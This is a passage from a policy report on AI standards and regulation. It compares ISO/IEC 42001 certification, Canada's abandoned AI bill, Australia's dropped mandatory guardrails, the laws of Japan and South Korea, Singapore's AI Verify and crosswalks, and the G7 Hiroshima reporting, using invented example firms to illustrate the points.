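But the bank sees the certificate, not the audit report, which the certifier must keep confidential unless Quayside consents or the law requires disclosure. So the bank won't know about the untested update unless Quayside tells it. The bank also has to check what the certificate covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four named services, including Bedrock, its platform for building on AI models. Customers of other AWS services could not rely on that announcement.

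Like any management system certificate, Quayside's covers the company's processes, not its software. Under ISO/IEC 42006 the certificate must state that it does not authorise product labelling, and Quayside may not put the certifier's mark on the software. The general rules also specify that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Auditors check whether the system enables the company to meet its legal duties, but they don't determine whether it has met them.

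The gaps are larger for the most dangerous systems. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no capability threshold (a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop), requires no particular test result, and contains no condition for halting a model. If a developer's model turned out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, the developer would have to assess that risk and compare it with its own criteria. Its managers could then accept the remaining risk and release the model, and an auditor who found the paperwork in order would have no grounds in the standard to refuse a certificate. The guidance mentions turning off features and rolling back a system, but only as examples of what a plan for managing failures might contain.

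An auditor who finds an immediate and significant danger must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. They may change the audit or end it. They have no duty under the rules to alert a regulator, and confidentiality prevents them from doing so unless the law requires it. A government that wants early warning from auditors would have to write that duty into law.

Leaving the numbers out makes sense because the same text has to work for a music service and a cancer clinic, and no single error rate would suit both. The standard is meant to be combined with others for a company's sector, and lists ISO 13485, for medical devices, as one example. This works where somebody has already written the sector's limits. In 2023 SC 42 had not written any for general-purpose models, so a government that cited ISO/IEC 42001 in a law would have imposed a duty to manage risk without deciding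 how much risk was too much.

### Who has adopted it

Companies can seek certification against the ISO text wherever they are, but a national edition makes the standard easier to cite in local rules and contracts. Standards Australia publishes an Australian edition, and Singapore has national editions of both the standard and its rules for auditors (Singapore Standards eShop, *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). European bodies have adopted the text too, and the Slovenian edition appeared in May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act.

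BSI issued its first certificate to KPMG Australia, part of the accounting and consulting network. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own in August 2026 and said it could share the experience with clients. Consultancies have a commercial reason to get certified early, since they can then sell advice on the process, so the early holders are a poor guide to how much ordinary companies want the certificate. Some frontier developers, including Anthropic, have also obtained one.

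The older standards have far more certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 valid certificates for ISO 9001 at the end of 2024, 676,232 for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the sixteen standards it covers. The annual survey counts only accredited certificates, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), so it leaves out any issued by unaccredited auditors.

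### Whether older management standards changed behaviour

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 work the same way as the AI standard. The company writes the procedures, sets most of the targets and pays an outside auditor to check them. Researchers have had much longer to study the results of these two standards.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined about 3,700 American industrial facilities, some of which had joined ISO 14001. Because well-run plants may be more likely to seek certification, Potoski and Prakash used a statistical model that tries to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between plants that join and plants that don't. They found that joining improved compliance with government regulations.

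*Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, sales, employment and pay grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can't rule out that ambitious companies both grow faster and seek certification, so the standard may have caused less of the growth than the figures suggest.

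These findings give some reason to expect that ISO/IEC 42001 will improve how companies keep records, follow procedures and meet their existing obligations, but they are weaker evidence that it will make AI safer. The American plants already had legal limits on pollution and inspectors who recorded violations, and ISO 14001 helped them stay within those limits, whereas Quayside chose its 90 per cent figure itself. A factory's equipment may also stay much the same between yearly audits, while an AI company can replace its model several times. A certifier that visits each December would examine those changes afterwards, from whatever records the company had kept.

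## 2022 to 2025: Planned AI laws give way to standards and guidance

While SC 42 was still drafting ISO/IEC 42001, the Canadian government proposed a law that would have drawn its detailed requirements from international standards. The Australian government proposed something similar in 2024. By the end of 2025 neither plan was going ahead, and Japan had passed an AI law that carries no penalties. Singapore never proposed a general AI law and built testing tools instead. Canadian and Australian ministers had first presented voluntary guidance as preparation for binding duties, but that guidance became the policy instead.

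### What Canada's bill would have required

The Canadian government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which dealt mostly with privacy. The Act would have covered "high-impact" AI systems in commercial use and left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022) gave examples: software that screens people for jobs or credit, biometric identification, recommendation systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, and systems critical to health and safety, such as medical triage.

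Suppose Carrick Triage, the invented Adelaide firm, had sold its referral software to a chain of private clinics in Toronto. Carrick would have had to assess the risk of harm and biased results before the sale, take steps to reduce it, and document the software's limits. The clinics would have had to monitor the software in use. If the software caused or was likely to cause material harm, the businesses responsible would have had to notify the industry minister, who could have demanded records or ordered an independent audit. If harm was imminent, the minister could have ordered the clinics to stop using the software, a power nobody has under ISO/IEC 42001.

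The bill provided for prosecution in serious cases and for fines, though the government first had to write separate regulations for the fines. It also created three new crimes. The first was training or using an AI system with personal information while knowing that the information had been obtained unlawfully. The second was releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. The third was releasing a system in order to defraud the public, if the loss then occurred.

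The Government of Canada planned to base the detailed measures on international standards and best practices. After Parliament passed the bill, the government would spend two years consulting and drafting, and then focus on education for the first years before punishing anyone. Even if the bill had passed in 2023, companies would have faced little risk of penalties under it until at least 2026.

As first written, the bill covered complete systems but not the models inside them, so a researcher who published a model would have had no duties under it. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent amendments to the parliamentary committee studying the bill. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the amendments would have extended the bill to every general-purpose model and set requirements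 on data, impact assessment, testing and human oversight.

### A voluntary code to cover the wait

ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill, and the Canadian government wanted something in place sooner than the bill's timetable allowed. On 27 September 2023 it launched a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, effective the same day (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct*, 2023). A year later, a briefing from the federal industry department, ISED, still described the code as a "critical bridge" to the Act (*Question Period Note*, 2024).

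The code (ISED, 2023) separates companies that develop a system from companies that run one. Developers of systems open to the public make the most commitments, including outside audits before release, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make the system misbehave), a published description of the training data, and a free way to detect content that the system generated. Companies that run somebody else's model commit to watching for harmful uses and to making clear that users are dealing with a machine if they might mistake it for a person.

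These commitments are more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each company choose its own tests. But an outside auditor visits companies certified under the standard every year, while the code has no way to check whether signatories keep their commitments. Signatories file no reports with the government, and the code sets no penalty for breaking a commitment.

The code had more than 30 signatories in November 2024. Six more organisations joined in March 2025, bringing the total to 46, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The signatories include Cohere, Canada's leading model developer, and many organisations that use AI. BlackBerry, TELUS, Mastercard, IBM and Salesforce have signed, as have a charity for blind people and the body that regulates Quebec's real estate brokers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,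 Meta and Microsoft, whose products prompted the code, are not on the list.

### Why the bill died

On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament at the request of the prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Prorogation ends a session and all its unfinished bills, according to the law firm Blakes (2025). These included Bill C-27, which a committee was still reviewing clause by clause, according to another firm, Gowling WLG.

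That explains when the bill died, but the government had already had two and a half years to pass it. In *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2025), Blair Attard-Frost blamed the way ministers had prepared it. They had consulted a select group of industry representatives, largely in private, and left out unions, civil society and the communities most exposed to the technology. The committee then heard 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs. Many objected that the duties were vague and that the regulator would not be independent, since the proposed AI and Data Commissioner would have worked under the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations. A legal commentary on Mondaq also criticized the limited consultation and noted that many people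 had not expected an AI law inside a privacy bill.

The Liberals won the 2025 election and took the lighter approach to AI that Attard-Frost had expected from a Conservative government. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (The Canadian Press, 2025). The Liberals could have tabled their bill again after the election but chose not to. By the end of 2025 the voluntary code had been in place for more than two years, and the government was no longer preparing the law that the code was meant to lead to.

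### Australia publishes nearly the same rules twice

The Australian government initially thought voluntary rules were not enough. In January 2024, after a public consultation, it reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments could not prevent harm. On 5 September 2024 it published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, with ten guardrails that any organisation could adopt, and a proposal to make ten guardrails compulsory for high-risk AI. The voluntary guardrails, as listed in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, differ from the proposed compulsory ones only in the last item.

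| Guardrail | What Carrick Triage would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Make one senior manager answerable for its AI and publish how this works |
| 2. Risk management | List the ways a wrong ranking could hurt a patient and act on each |
| 3. Data governance and security | Record where its referral letters came from and protect them |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Compare rankings with doctors' own before release, and keep checking |
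| 5. Human oversight | Let a clinician overrule any ranking |
| 6. Informing users | Show staff that software produced the ranking |
| 7. Challenges | Give patients a way to contest a decision |
| 8. Supply chain transparency | Tell hospitals about its data, its model and known faults |
| 9. Records | Keep files that an outsider could check |
| 10. Voluntary version | Consult patients, doctors and others whom the software affects |
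| 10. Mandatory version | Undergo a conformity assessment to certify that it meets the guardrails |

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* describes better record-keeping under the voluntary standard as preparation for the conformity assessments. Bloch and Orban (2024), of the law firm Allens, likewise told clients that the documents indicated which principles were likely to appear in legislation.

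The mandatory guardrails would have helped Carrick more than the voluntary standard, even though the two lists were nearly identical. The government proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, so the American company that supplies Carrick's model would have had its own duties. Under the voluntary standard, Carrick could rely only on its contract with that company. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reasoned that a business using a model may lack the information or resources to fix problems that arose in training.

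For other systems, the government proposed to judge risk by the possible effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, and on groups and society. Software that decides whether an applicant suits a job would count as high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms would probably not. The government offered three ways to legislate: amend each sector's laws, pass a framework law that changes them together, or write an Australian AI Act. The paper also raised the possibility of letting companies show compliance by meeting a recognised standard, as in Europe. That could have given ISO/IEC 42001 legal weight in Australia.

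Australia took its proposed definition of general-purpose AI, with small changes, and parts of its first guardrail from the amendments to Canada's bill. Four months later that bill, one of the two pieces of legislation Australia had meant to match, had died.

### The Productivity Commission's objection

In August 2025, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, an interim report by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails. It recommended that each regulator first do a "gap analysis", a review of which AI harms its existing laws already cover. Where there was a gap, the government should first try to amend those laws, then consider a new technology-neutral law, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Parliament had already passed a technology-neutral law in 2024, when it banned sharing sexual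 images without consent, whether real or fake.

Carrick is an example of the duplication that worried the Commission. If the medicines and devices regulator treats Carrick's software as a medical device, Carrick already has to show that it is safe. The regulator had compared its rules with the ten guardrails and found close parallels for all of them. If the guardrails had become mandatory, Carrick would have had to prove the same things twice, without making patients any safer.

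The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), objected that the proposal did not account for what existing law could do, that it could cover even common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that it regulated processes such as risk management and testing, which do not directly prevent harm.

The duplication argument is sound for medical devices, but it has little bearing on uses that no specialist regulator oversees. The rule on general-purpose models was meant to cover ChatGPT and similar tools, because the department believed nobody could foresee all their uses. The objection to process rules applies equally to ISO/IEC 42001 and to the voluntary guardrails, which the Commission praised. It supports setting limits on harm at least as strongly as it supports leaving the process rules voluntary.

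The Commission accepted that some products need their own rules. It gave the example of cars, where importers must show that each car model meets Australian design rules before anyone may drive it on a public road. Frontier models are also imported products that Australian buyers cannot inspect. The Commission did not make this comparison, but its example shows that a country with a small market can set entry conditions for foreign manufacturers when it thinks a defect would be serious enough.

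### Australia drops the mandatory version

On 21 October 2025 the government replaced the ten guardrails with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six essential practices. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), a page updated since, calls the guidance a simplified successor. A company that had spent a year adopting the ten guardrails, partly to prepare for the planned law, now had fewer practices to follow, and the law was no longer in prospect.

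The National AI Plan followed on 2 December. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, builds on existing law and leaves each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. It does not mention the mandatory guardrails or explain why the government abandoned them. It announces an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test advanced models and advise regulators, but gives the institute no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

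The Commission published its final report on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, so it could only welcome a decision already made. Any influence it had on the plan came through its interim report in August.

### Japan passes a law without penalties

Japan had decided against general AI requirements in 2021, so it had no stricter plan to abandon. In April 2024 the economy and communications ministries merged their earlier guidelines into the voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*. These set out ten shared principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and give separate advice to companies that develop AI, provide it as a service or use it in their work. The ministries had revised the guidelines twice by March 2025, in keeping with their chosen "agile" method.

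In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect that September. Most of its duties fall on the state. The Act sets up a headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national AI plan and issue guidelines that fit international norms. Businesses must try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with the government's measures.

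Suppose Quayside Talent, the invented Singapore firm from the previous section, sells its ranking software to an employer in Osaka and the software keeps rejecting qualified women. The Japanese government can study the case, ask Quayside for information and offer guidance or advice. If Quayside doesn't reply, it fails in its duty to cooperate, but the Act gives the government no power to fine it, inspect it or order it to stop. Japan's law against sex discrimination in hiring still applies to the employer. The Productivity Commission concluded that the Act appears to impose minimal responsibilities and contains no enforcement measures.

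Official advice can still have an effect. A large Japanese manufacturer deals with the economy ministry constantly and has more reasons to stay on good terms with it than a foreign developer with a small Tokyo office.

### South Korea chooses binding rules

South Korea's parliament, by contrast, passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The Productivity Commission found that only South Korea and the American state of Colorado had enacted broad AI laws in the OECD outside the European Union.

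| | Canada's bill | Japan's AI Promotion Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Died in January 2025 | In force | In force |
| Main duties on companies | Assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems | Cooperate with government measures | Manage the risks of high-impact systems and very large models; tell users about generative AI and label its output |
| Getting information | Minister could order records or an audit | Government can ask | Ministry can investigate |
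| Stopping a company | Minister could order it to stop if harm was imminent | No power | Ministry can order it to end or correct a violation |
| Fines | Yes, after further regulations | None | Up to 30 million won, about US$20,000 |

The Korean Act applies to conduct abroad that affects users in South Korea, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative there. Its safety duties for very large models start at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure that Schwab and colleagues used to identify frontier developers. A middle-sized economy can therefore write duties for companies based elsewhere, but it is harder to judge whether they will obey. The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, which covers all of 2026.

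### Reasons the governments gave

The reason Australian ministers stressed most was their confidence in existing law. They cited a Treasury review which found that people who buy AI products have the same strong consumer protections as buyers of other goods. In 2022 the Government of Canada had concluded that its existing laws were not enough. Its consumer, privacy and human rights laws applied to AI, but many sensitive uses had no sector regulator, and a victim of a biased system might never learn of the bias. For example, an applicant whom Quayside's software ranks last sees only a rejection letter, so she has no reason to complain.

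The second stated reason was cost. The Productivity Commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over a decade and feared that heavy rules would reduce that gain. It reported that the prospect of regulation was holding companies back. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. MYOB, an accounting software company, asked for clarity about timing and liability. Montu, a healthcare company, said that unclear rules made firms hesitate, but that having no clear rules also created risks. The Commission said it could not tell how much these worries had reduced investment.

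These complaints were about uncertainty at least as much as strictness. In September 2024 the same industry association, the AIIA (2024), had urged the government to adopt the guardrails swiftly so that they would be in place before the next election. No law had passed by the election in May 2025, and the association soon told the Commission that it preferred to use existing frameworks. Deciding quickly to adopt the guardrails might have ended the wait as effectively as dropping them did.

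Canada's government talked more about competition. Solomon said he feared that other countries would leapfrog Canada, according to HR Reporter's *Ottawa emphasizes need for 'competitive advantage' with AI*. CPA Ontario, the accountants' professional body, reported that he also wanted a middle path between the EU and the United States, which he described as "light, tight, right" regulation. The slogan is vague, but the priorities he announced with it were to expand the AI industry, increase adoption and build trust.

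Officials also considered market size. Australia imports much of the AI it uses, and most of its producers want to sell abroad, so the Productivity Commission wanted the country to be a "regulation taker" that follows rules made elsewhere. But it found that other countries had not agreed on rules. Across the OECD, places with no AI-specific law produced 49 per cent of economic output, those with narrow laws 16 per cent and those with broad laws 35 per cent. This split strengthens the case for consensus standards, since ISO/IEC 42001 was one of the few AI texts that countries in all three groups had voted on. It is a weaker argument against binding rules, because a government could have made a law and accepted the international standard as one way to comply.

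### Reasons that others inferred

Outsiders most readily attribute the change to pressure from the United States. Michael Geist (2025), a Canadian law professor, argued that the Trump administration's preference for growth over restriction left Canada with a difficult choice. Following Europe could drive companies and capital to the United States, while following Washington would leave Canada without an effective response to real harms. This argument concerns Canada's incentives and is not evidence that anyone in Washington demanded the change.

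The timing suggests American pressure but proves little. Canada scrapped a digital services tax at the end of June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, so such pressure could change Canadian policy on technology. But Solomon had announced the softer line on AI almost three weeks earlier. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentions a planned technology agreement with the United States in the same chapter that sets out its approach to AI law, but does not connect the two. Ministers rarely say publicly that they have yielded to an ally, so their silence doesn't rule out that possibility.

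Limited capacity is another plausible motive, though neither government gave it as a reason for abandoning its plan. Canada had intended to build up its commissioner's office gradually, starting with education. Australia's 2024–25 federal budget set aside just under A$40 million over five years for AI policy and capability, including work to clarify existing laws. A research data body and DIGI, a technology industry group, called for better-resourced regulators in their submissions to the Productivity Commission. Relying on existing law does not avoid this expense, because every regulator then needs to understand AI, rather than a single specialist one.

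Europe's difficulties came too late to explain much of the shift away from planned AI laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards meant to support them were not ready. The proposal may have reassured Australian ministers, who published their plan two weeks later, but it came after Solomon's change of position in June and the Productivity Commission's advice in August.

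### Whether companies followed the guidance

Governments that rely on voluntary guidance need to know whether anyone follows it, but there is little evidence. Canada knows how many organizations have signed its voluntary AI code but not how many have kept their commitments.

Australia has a better measure, the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024*, which the government released on the same day as the guardrails. The research firm Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 executives responsible for AI, and 78 per cent believed that their organisations were using it safely and responsibly. The survey found that belief correct in only 29 per cent of cases, which shows why a company's own account of its conduct is weak evidence. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 responsible practices the survey asked about. Because the survey was done before the guardrails were published, it describes the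 problem that voluntary guidance had to solve and cannot show whether the guidance worked.

The Productivity Commission relied partly on companies' own accounts. It noted from submissions that larger organisations, including Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, already followed approaches similar to the guardrails. These companies were addressing a government that was deciding whether to regulate them, but their accounts may well have been true, since banks and telecoms companies have had risk departments for decades. The Commission thought the guidance would most benefit smaller companies without such departments, which are also the least likely to write submissions.

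### The case against waiting

Critics in Australia objected more to pausing everything else until the gap analyses were finished than to the analyses themselves. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argued that delay could expose people and institutions to significant harm while AI spread into critical fields. Some submissions to the Commission supported doing the analyses without the pause.

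The Human Technology Institute and the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society argued that mandatory guardrails were necessary to enforce the laws Australia already had. Anti-discrimination law, for example, already forbids Quayside's customers to reject women because they are women, but an investigator needs test results and records to show that the software did this. No general law required Quayside to keep them, but the ninth guardrail would have.

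The Productivity Commission replied that this was not true of all laws, and that only a thorough review could show where the guardrails added anything. That is a fair point, and the medical device rules support it. But the Commission thereby conceded that the critics may be right about some laws, and the proposal to pause set no deadline for finding out which. Meanwhile, people who could not tell that software had harmed them bore the burden of the uncertainty.

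The reviews also left a gap, because each regulator examined uses of AI in its own field, such as banking. None was responsible for assessing whether a model was too dangerous to release at all. The National AI Plan gave that subject to the new institute, which could only study it and advise.

In response to critics, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary to deal with bad actors or broader harms. The plan named no event, test result or level of harm that would oblige ministers to act, but within a year they were drafting duties for frontier developers.

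## 2023 to 2026: Making national AI rules and tests compatible

By 2023, a company selling AI software in Singapore, Japan, Canada and Australia faced different voluntary guidance in each country. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analyses more than 500 AI standards and describes organisations that struggle to choose between overlapping texts or settle for superficial compliance. Governments responded to these differences by trying to make their documents compatible, which has meant three very different things.

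Compatibility can mean a shared vocabulary, so that "accurate" means the same thing to a tester in Tokyo and a buyer in Toronto. It can also mean matching requirements, so that work done under one country's framework counts towards another's. Acceptance of results is the most valuable kind and the hardest to achieve. It means that a foreign buyer or regulator accepts a test report or certificate from the seller's own country instead of asking for a new one. Quayside Talent, the invented Singapore firm whose software ranks job applicants, can save some staff time with a shared vocabulary or matching requirements, but only acceptance of results would spare it a second audit.

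### What AI Verify tests

Singapore has worked on all three. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a testing kit called AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022 and made the code public in June 2023. The kit combines a checklist of company practices with software that tests the model, and puts the results in one report. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under eleven principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. For each check, the company marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and points to its evidence, which is usually an internal document.

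For conventional models, the software tests fairness, explainability (which inputs drive a decision) and robustness (whether the model handles unexpected input). The company loads the model and a set of test data, and the software assesses the model only by its outputs.

Suppose Quayside loads the results from its earlier fairness test, in which the software shortlisted 75 per cent of qualified men and 63 per cent of qualified women. One common measure, the equal opportunity difference, is the gap between these rates, here 12 percentage points. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so Quayside still has to decide whether 12 points is too many. *Explaining the Crosswalk*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that Singapore's officials hoped testers around the world would gradually agree on workable standards for each industry.

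An AI Verify report at least shows readers where a company falls short. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), a 71-page report on a mock credit-risk model, lists the practices that the company had not fully adopted, such as telling people how it uses their personal data. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give this kind of detail. But a company can fill in AI Verify by itself, so a customer who wants an independent opinion has to ask for an outside tester.

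IMDA extended the kit to generative AI in May 2025. A separate tool, Project Moonshot, runs standard question sets and automated red teaming, which tries to provoke a model into harmful output. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses unacceptable risk. The 2025 edition of IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* includes such a plan in the evidence for one check, though the company decides what is unacceptable.

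In January 2026 IMDA added a voluntary framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. It recommends limiting what an agent can access before releasing it, naming the people responsible for it, testing and monitoring it, and training its users. If Quayside let its email tool reject applicants without a recruiter, the framework would suggest requiring human approval for that step, because a rejection is hard to undo. Singapore wrote this guidance on its own, as it had done with its first framework in 2019, and left international agreement for later.

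### What the crosswalks match

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. In October 2023 IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one for AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The table lists NIST's categories on the left and the reference numbers of related AI Verify checks on the right (NIST 2023). The same check can appear beside more than one category, as a check on internal reporting lines does for risk culture and for working with outsiders. The agencies left out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no software to match them with, so Quayside's 12-point result has no counterpart in the table.

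AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the AI Verify kit to ISO/IEC 42001. The row on impact assessment, control area A.5 of the standard, lists four ISO controls: a process for assessing impacts (A.5.2), documentation of the results (A.5.3), effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4) and effects on society (A.5.5). For AI Verify, the row gives three numbers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024), published five months earlier, gives the text those numbers refer to.

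| AI Verify check | What the company does | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety 4.1.1 | Sends those accountable for the system an assessment of its risks, and records the reasons for its decisions | Well, for the process and documentation controls |
| Safety 4.3.1 | Appoints someone who knows how customers use the model to review it after release | Loosely, since an impact assessment should begin before release |
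| Inclusive growth 11.1 | Ensures that development benefits individuals, society and the environment | Loosely, since it sets an aim and does not call for an analysis of who might be harmed |

None of the three mentions groups, although A.5.4 does. Quayside could complete all of them without asking whether its software treats women worse than men. AI Verify's fairness checks cover that, but the crosswalk puts them in a different row, beside the controls on system development. The table doesn't show how closely the items in each row match.

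The numbering had changed by the 2025 edition of AI Verify. There, the section numbers in this row lead to red teaming of generative models (4.1.1), documentation of intended uses (4.3.1) and environmental effects (11.1), and the risk assessment is at 4.2.1. The crosswalk matches three of the standard's nine control areas (policies, resources and the use of AI systems) only to a twelfth section, which the 2025 edition does not have. A crosswalk needs updating whenever either document changes, just as a law that cites a dated standard needs updating when the standard is revised.

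IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much more detailed, with a separate line for each action suggested in NIST's guidance on generative AI. But nineteen of those actions are matched to the same AI Verify check, on gathering feedback from people outside the company. A company that has passed the check may therefore have taken one of the nineteen actions or all of them.

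NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* collects such tables, including Korean and Japanese ones and several for ISO standards. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST checks that each table reflects NIST's framework accurately, but does not endorse the other document or guarantee that either document fully covers the other.

NIST's framework now works as a hub because so many governments have mapped their guidance to it. Matching eight frameworks pair by pair would take 28 tables, but matching seven of them to the eighth takes only seven. But errors add up when matches are chained. If Quayside matches AI Verify to Japan's guidelines through NIST's framework, it relies on two loose matches.

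### Shared words in Japan and Southeast Asia

Japan and the United States began by comparing their terms. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, from April 2024, sets the terms in NIST's framework beside those in Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*. NIST defines accuracy as how close a result comes to the true value, while the Japanese guidelines define it as the AI working satisfactorily for the requirements. Under the Japanese definition, a model that wrongly rejects 8 per cent of good applicants could be called accurate if the customer had asked only for an error rate of 10 per cent or less. The Japanese guidelines do not define validation, explainability or privacy.

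A second table, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, compares how the documents treat 39 topics. The entry for 33 of them is "No differences noted", which, according to a footnote, does not mean there are none. Explainability is among the 33, even though the terminology table shows that only the American framework defines it. The six differences include red teaming, which NIST recommends more strongly, and retiring a system, where NIST focuses on doing it safely and Japan on telling the people affected. The tables would help a Japanese company read the American framework, but they don't commit anyone in either country to accept the other's paperwork.

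The ten governments then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later. The guide covers the same four subjects as Singapore's 2019 framework. It let Singapore spread its approach without negotiating a treaty and gave its neighbours a text they could adapt. They could also go further, as Vietnam did by passing a binding AI law in December 2025. Companies exporting there now have duties that the guide does not mention.

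### Getting tests accepted

Singapore then turned to testing, which is harder to agree on. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that the risks worth testing depended on the application, that suitable test data rarely existed beforehand, and that checking only the final output could miss where a system had gone wrong. They also found that one model could grade another's answers if people checked the grader.

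These results were useful to the organisations that took part, but they make it harder to use one country's test reports in another. If each hospital or bank needs its own test data, a good score in Singapore is weak evidence that the same model will work well in a clinic in Osaka. A foreign buyer can reuse the test method more easily than the score.

That helps explain Singapore's next step. In April 2026 it hosted SC 42's plenary, the first in Southeast Asia, with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that Singapore had proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, which builds on AI Verify and on IMDA's testing guide for applications that use language models. If the proposal succeeds, two laboratories in different countries could test the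 same system and get comparable results, though buyers would still have to set their own pass marks. ISO allows 36 months to reach the approval stage, so publication could come as late as 2029, or later with an extension.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have come closest to being accepted abroad, because accreditors recognize one another. A customer in Toronto has some reason to trust Quayside's auditor but can still ask for more assurance.

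### The Hiroshima reports

Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, to seek compatibility among companies. That year's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, invited companies to answer a common set of questions about the code. It published the first answers, from 19 organisations, that April.

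The OECD lists 25 reports published in 2025 and another 35 published in 2026 up to 19 November. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both years. No organisation from Singapore or Australia has reported, although the framework is open to companies outside the G7, and companies from India and Romania have used it.

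The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use them (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. Two of them, Mistral AI and SoftBank, had no 2026 report on the list by 19 November.

The quality of the reports is harder to judge than their number. The OECD publishes the answers in full without screening or verifying them, and taking part is not a certification. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, has reported in both years alongside OpenAI. According to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the OECD's analysis of the first round found that many organisations were using more sophisticated methods to evaluate risk, including adversarial testing, but this finding is based on what the organisations chose to write about themselves. Because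 they all answer the same questions, a buyer can still see which companies describe their testing in detail and which answer in generalities.

### What happens at the European border

Compatibility matters most where the rules are binding. The EU's AI Act covers companies outside Europe that sell high-risk systems there, including software that ranks job applicants. If a retailer in Munich wants to buy Quayside's software, Quayside will hope that European regulators accept its new ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

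As with Carrick's certificate in Berlin, Quayside's brings no presumption of conformity, because the ISO text is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act also differ in substance. The standard lets Quayside decide how much risk is acceptable, while the Act requires it to reduce risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against.

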